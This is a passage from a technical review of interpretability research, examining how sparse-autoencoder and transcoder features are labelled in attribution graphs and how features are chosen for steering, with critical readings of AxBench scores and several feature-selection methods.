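A smaller exploratory experiment by one person in 2026 raises doubts about how to score such labels. It compared labels based on a feature's top five activating passages with labels based on another model's plain-language descriptions of the activations. On 40 features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, both kinds of label scored close to chance at identifying other activating passages. This is little evidence against labels in general, because the sample was small and five passages may have produced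 labels that were too narrow. Both tests also measured only how well labels fit activating text, which would be the wrong standard for a "say X" label.

The same person proposed sorting features into four classes before labelling them:

1. **Input:** the text up to the token that activates the feature most is similar across examples.
2. **Output:** the text after that token is similar.
3. **Cross:** a pattern appears only when one considers the text on both sides.
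4. **Obscure:** no clear pattern appears in either the text or the promoted tokens.

The first two classes would be labelled automatically with little computation, the third would go to a stronger language model, and the fourth to a person. This could save a lot of work, but the proposal was untested when it appeared. It also defines output features by the text that follows them, so it would probably classify the 6-and-9 addition feature as an output feature for 5. Measuring promoted tokens as well would only partly fix this, because the feature does promote numbers ending in 5.

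A more thorough method could test the input side and output side of every node separately, as Liu and colleagues do for SAE features. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs has 55 nodes after the default pruning, and labelling them all with Liu and colleagues' agent would take about 42 million tokens. That is a lot for one prompt, although some features would appear again in later graphs, where their labels could be reused. It may make more sense to test only the nodes that a researcher's main claim depends on.

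### Nodes that resist a single label

The 6-and-9 feature detects a pair of final digits, directly promotes answers ending in 5, and activates other features that represent the sum. The label "6 + 9" explains the edges into the node, while "say a number ending in 5" explains many of the edges out of it. A reader following a path needs both, so the case for two-part labels is stronger in an attribution graph than in a list of features.

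For other nodes, the important effect comes later and runs through other features. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed them, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

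These seem to be the ordinary features for the word "rabbit", so their activating text supports a detection label. That label would be misleading here, because the word had not yet appeared in the poem. "Say rabbit" would also be misleading, because the next word was "His". The features influenced the choice of "like" and later activated separate "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The team had to trace the features' effects through the graph and then intervene on them before it could describe them as a plan for the final word.

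Such paths are harder to verify as they get longer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. They also made the same edits in the original model and in the version the graph describes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. A label that depends on a distant effect therefore needs a direct test of that effect.

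Frozen attention can hide a node's role altogether. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to features for the letter B. Three other features seem to fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. They probably affect which option the model attends to, but the graph doesn't trace influences on attention. With correct detection labels, a reader would know when these features fire but would still be missing the most important part of the explanation, which is how they affect the answer.

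Some labels are true only of a feature's role on one prompt. For an invented organisation, the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different ways. When the model wrote the acronym, it mattered that the word begins with D, which would be irrelevant in most sentences about digital cameras. They also put a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" in a "Michael Jordan" group. This is reasonable when explaining why the model answers "basketball", but the group's label would be a poor description of when that feature fires on other prompts.

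The same problem affects "say X" labels. The team collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder got larger. Each feature may promote "during" in a particular kind of context, which the short label leaves out. Two graphs can therefore both contain a node labelled "say during" even though the model used different features to produce the word.

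## Choosing features to steer with

Someone who wants a model to write about baseball needs a feature that has that effect. They could search the published labels for "baseball", though most labels describe the text that activates a feature, or they could amplify candidate features and see what the model writes. If a feature's effect matters more for steering than what activates it, choosing by effect should work better than choosing by label.

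### AxBench

Most comparisons use AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025. It includes 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature, drawn from layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B. The concept comes from the feature's existing label. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while the researchers steer it towards an unrelated concept, such as baseball. A language-model judge then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether it includes the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

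S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A slightly awkward poem about baseball might get ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A page that only repeats the word "baseball" would score 0, and so would a good poem about the sea.

Arad and colleagues reproduce Wu and colleagues' published scores:

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
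|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations on text containing the concept | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights on such text | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns to detect the concept and steer towards it from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
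| SAE | Amplifies the feature whose label is the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAE features did worse than DiffMean, which only subtracts one average from another, and far worse than a prompt. SAE-A, in the last row, ignores the published labels and picks the feature that best detects each concept, yet it steers no better than features chosen by label. Poor descriptions of triggers therefore can't fully explain the low scores.

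### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues replied that many of these features were unsuitable for steering, regardless of their labels. They proposed discarding features with a low output score, which measures how much amplifying a feature raises the probability of a token on its projected list. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card.

Two features in Gemma-2 2B illustrate the team's argument. The "primary" feature has a high input score, and the "hair" feature has a high output score. The team amplified each one while the model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength, the model produced the same sentence about a woman in black clothes with either feature. With "hair" at a well-chosen strength, it produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it produced only "hair hair hair". The team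 reported that "primary" had no such range of useful strengths, and at high strength the model mostly repeated "school".

At medium strength, however, steering with the "primary" feature produced a sentence about a teacher responsible for teaching the woman's son. The team records this as no steering effect, but the sentence is fluent and about school. One sentence could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the feature steers towards primary education, and the output score doesn't capture this because it depends on a short list of tokens.

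The team's first large test has the same limitation. It counts how many tokens from the projected list appear in up to 20 tokens of generated text, averaged over 50 openings. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this count from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But the output score and the count both depend on tokens from the same list, so they should agree to some extent. AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge checks the generated text for the concept named in the label.

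On AxBench, the team obtained these scores with different minimum output scores:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, comparing their best filtered scores with the published scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Their own run without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with that run, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the claimed gain at layer 31 was present before filtering.

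They suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions, or because language-model judges are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while later replications of AxBench used models from the GPT-4o family. The order of averaging may also matter. They say they averaged each quality over five answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean for each answer first. For example, if one fluent answer follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, and another does the reverse, each scores 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the qualities first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score, and it can hide the conflict between concept and instruction that the benchmark was designed to expose.

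The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Arad and colleagues compared scores from their own judge, on only the concepts that survived the filter, with published scores for all the concepts. In this comparison, their SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. At layer 20, they report that the SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, which matches the ratio to LoRA's 0.602. Against ReFT-r1's 0.630, it would be 87%. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered SAEs at both layers.

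### Why amplifying "contact" produces "lenses"

The few features with both high input scores and high output scores tend to steer less well than their scores suggest. A single word seems to describe both their input and their output, but steering with them tends to make the model write a collocate of that word, meaning another word that often appears with it. For example, the layer 18 feature for "contact" made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". Other features produced "into" instead of "enter", "term" instead of "long", and "statement" instead of "mission".

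The likely reason is that later layers use the feature to identify the word the model has just read. Adding its direction makes the current token look like "contact", so those layers predict what usually follows "contact". The steering continues as the model writes, so it keeps predicting "lenses".

Arad and colleagues checked this using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

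PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If "contact lenses" occurs 1,000 times as often as the two words' separate frequencies would suggest, its PMI is the logarithm of 1,000. For features with input scores of at least 0.1, the words the model wrote had a higher PMI with the feature's top projected token, regardless of the feature's output score. For features with only a high output score, the average PMI was negative. Those features usually make the model write the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. The check used only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but its results fit the examples well.

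A high output score is therefore not enough to show that steering with a feature will produce the concept in its label. The layer 18 feature, for example, might suit someone who wants text about contact lenses, but it would not suit someone who wants text about getting in touch with people.

### Choosing by the size of the effect

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, dropped the projected list altogether. They amplify a feature after the words "From my experience," and measure how much the probability of the model's top next token changes. With k set to 1, as in their experiments, their measure is

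ΔC = −log p_steered + log p_ordinary

where each p is the probability of whichever token is then at the top. If amplification raises it from 20% to 80%, ΔC is about −1.4. They select the features with the largest changes in either direction. The measure takes no account of which token the model favours, so it selects features for the size of their effect and not for its meaning.

They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Gemma-2 9B, and tested 100 features from each with AxBench's score, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average scores were:

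| Features kept | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The last two rows use the same model, judge and number of selected features, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing against published scores. But Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best. The best of several small subsets will look good partly by luck, and they tested the output-score method only at the subset size that worked best for the other method. The table also shows gains of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score, well below the 52.52% average that the paper reports. That average may be the mean of the percentage gains for each SAE.

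Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with better labels steer better. They scored each SAE by how well a language model could use its labels, written from activating text, to predict which new passages activate the features. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this score and the steering score was 0.298. If there were no ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for some of the densest.

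The link is modest and is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a better label steers better within one SAE. The label also defines the concept the judge looks for, so a more accurate label could raise the steering score without any change in the feature's effect.

The paper claims that the link between label quality and steering disappears among the features that steer best, but the reported correlation of −0.069 is between label quality and the percentage gain from selection. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100%, although it steers better both before and after selection. The result therefore suggests that label quality doesn't predict how much selection will help, but it provides little evidence about whether label quality predicts how well the selected features steer.

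### Better labels without an effect test

Jørgensen and Hansen, in May 2026, achieved high scores mainly by matching triggers more carefully. Their matching of features to Stack Exchange tags covered layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma-2 9B. A feature counts as detecting a tag if it fires on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag. They scored each match by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN)

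where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts. This favours features that fire almost exclusively on one topic, even if they miss some mentions of it. They then discarded features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

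For several forums, the average steering score was close to LoRA's published score. Prompting still scored higher, and its score was also higher than before, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is a simpler concept than most of AxBench's labels. LoRA had to steer towards the original concepts, so its score is not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas they report that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features.

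Simpler labels probably don't account for the whole improvement. On the concept score, the only part of the judgment that depends on the label, steering with the new method's features nearly matched prompting, while steering with random features and their Neuronpedia labels fell clearly short. The new method's features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, even without the output-score filter. Removing that filter from the full method made only a modest difference.

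These results are the best evidence that features for steering can be chosen by what activates them, if the match is strict. They are hard to reconcile with the results for SAE-A, which also selected features that were good detectors but brought no improvement. One difference is that SAE-A needed a feature for every concept on AxBench's list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the concepts with the cleanest features.

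The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to steered text that was about the labelled topic or something very close to it. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave some more generous scores than GPT-4o-mini did, though the trial showed no clear bias towards any steering method. Small differences between methods on AxBench therefore deserve some caution.

### Adding features that write in similar directions

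In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and Zou studied steering with a hundred or more features at once. Existing methods compare activations on two sets of examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences, and select the features that differ most. But an SAE may split one concept among several features, some of which rarely fire on the examples. The new method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. It chooses the first features by what activates them and the added ones partly by what they add to the model's activations.

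They tested it by adding it to four existing selection methods on three tasks: answering from a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training (measured by accuracy), making film reviews more positive (rated by GPT-4o-mini), and avoiding toxic text (scored by the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector). Across Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2 2B, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average. In Gemma-3 12B, they rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

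These comparisons keep the model, task and number of features the same. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for a method that had made Llama write meaningless text when it used more features, though fluency was stable at the setting reported. The added features are not always obviously related to the ones that brought them in. For example, a feature whose label concerns medical test results brought in one labelled as punctuation that marks a pause. Liu, Wang and Zou did not compare their method with the output score or use AxBench, so their results can't be ranked against the others.

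### DAFI's filter

In September 2026, DAFI's developers used the agent's descriptions of each feature's input side, output side and the link between them to choose among the features in AxBench's 500 pairs for layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. A language-model judge used DAFI's descriptions and scores to assess whether each feature was likely to steer well. The developers compared this filter with the output-score filter, using the same steered text and AxBench scores for both.

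Liu and colleagues calculated the average steering score at every level of coverage (the share of pairs that a filter keeps) rather than at a single cut-off, and measured the area under the resulting curve. By this measure, they found that DAFI's filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which scored 0.140.

If both percentages refer to the same measure, filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering. That conflicts with Arad and colleagues' results on the 9B model and with Wang and colleagues' results on SAEs for this 2B model. Wang and colleagues chose the most favourable cut-offs, which may explain part of the difference. The SAEs and layers also differed. At the least, the output score doesn't seem to help reliably across settings.

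DAFI's advantage is plausible, because its output description can show that a feature has a strong effect unrelated to the concept in its label. The output score can't show this, because it doesn't depend on the label. The comparison between the filters is fair except that DAFI's descriptions take far more computation. Even with DAFI's filter, the average steering score was only about 0.17 out of 2.

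### Better features or fewer concepts

AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. If the features for four of ten concepts score 0.5 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.2. A filter that keeps only the four good features raises the average to 0.5 without making any concept easier to steer towards. If the discarded concepts still counted as 0, the average would remain 0.2.

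This also limits how many concepts Arad and colleagues' filter can have kept. Steering scores are never negative, so the survivors' total can't exceed the total for all the concepts. If s is the share that survived,

s × (average after filtering) ≤ average before filtering

At layer 20, s is at most 0.293/0.546, or 54%. At layer 31 it is at most 82%. The true shares could be much lower, and the paper doesn't give them for AxBench. In its separate random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01, ten times less strict, removed about 60%. The methods compare as follows:

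| Method | Share kept | Same concepts with and without selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Output score of at least 0.1 | At most 54% (layer 20) and 82% (layer 31) | No |
| Change in token confidence | Between about 1% and 40% of the features tested, depending on the SAE | No |
| Stack Exchange tags | 50 feature–tag pairs per forum, from an SAE with about 131,000 features | No |
| Similar decoder directions | All three tasks | Yes |
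| DAFI's filter | Every share up to 100% | No, but it is compared with the output score at equal shares |

Only the method based on similar decoder directions was tested on a fixed set of goals, and its gains were small. The other methods' higher averages show that their filters can predict which features will steer well, but not that choosing by effect finds a better feature for a given concept. Arad and colleagues' comparison with random filtering doesn't show this either, because random filtering removes easy and hard concepts alike.

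A direct test would collect several candidate features for each concept on a fixed list. One group would choose among the candidates by label, and another by measured effect. Both groups would have to steer towards every concept on the list. SAE-A had the right design, but its features were chosen by what activates them.

How much this matters depends on whether the person steering starts with a set of features or with a subject. A researcher who has an SAE and wants to know which of its features can change the model's behaviour can use the output score as a quick first check, and loses nothing by skipping the features that fail it. But the filter doesn't help someone who needs the model to write about a particular subject if it rejects the only feature for that subject. Going by AxBench's scores, that person would do better to write a prompt.
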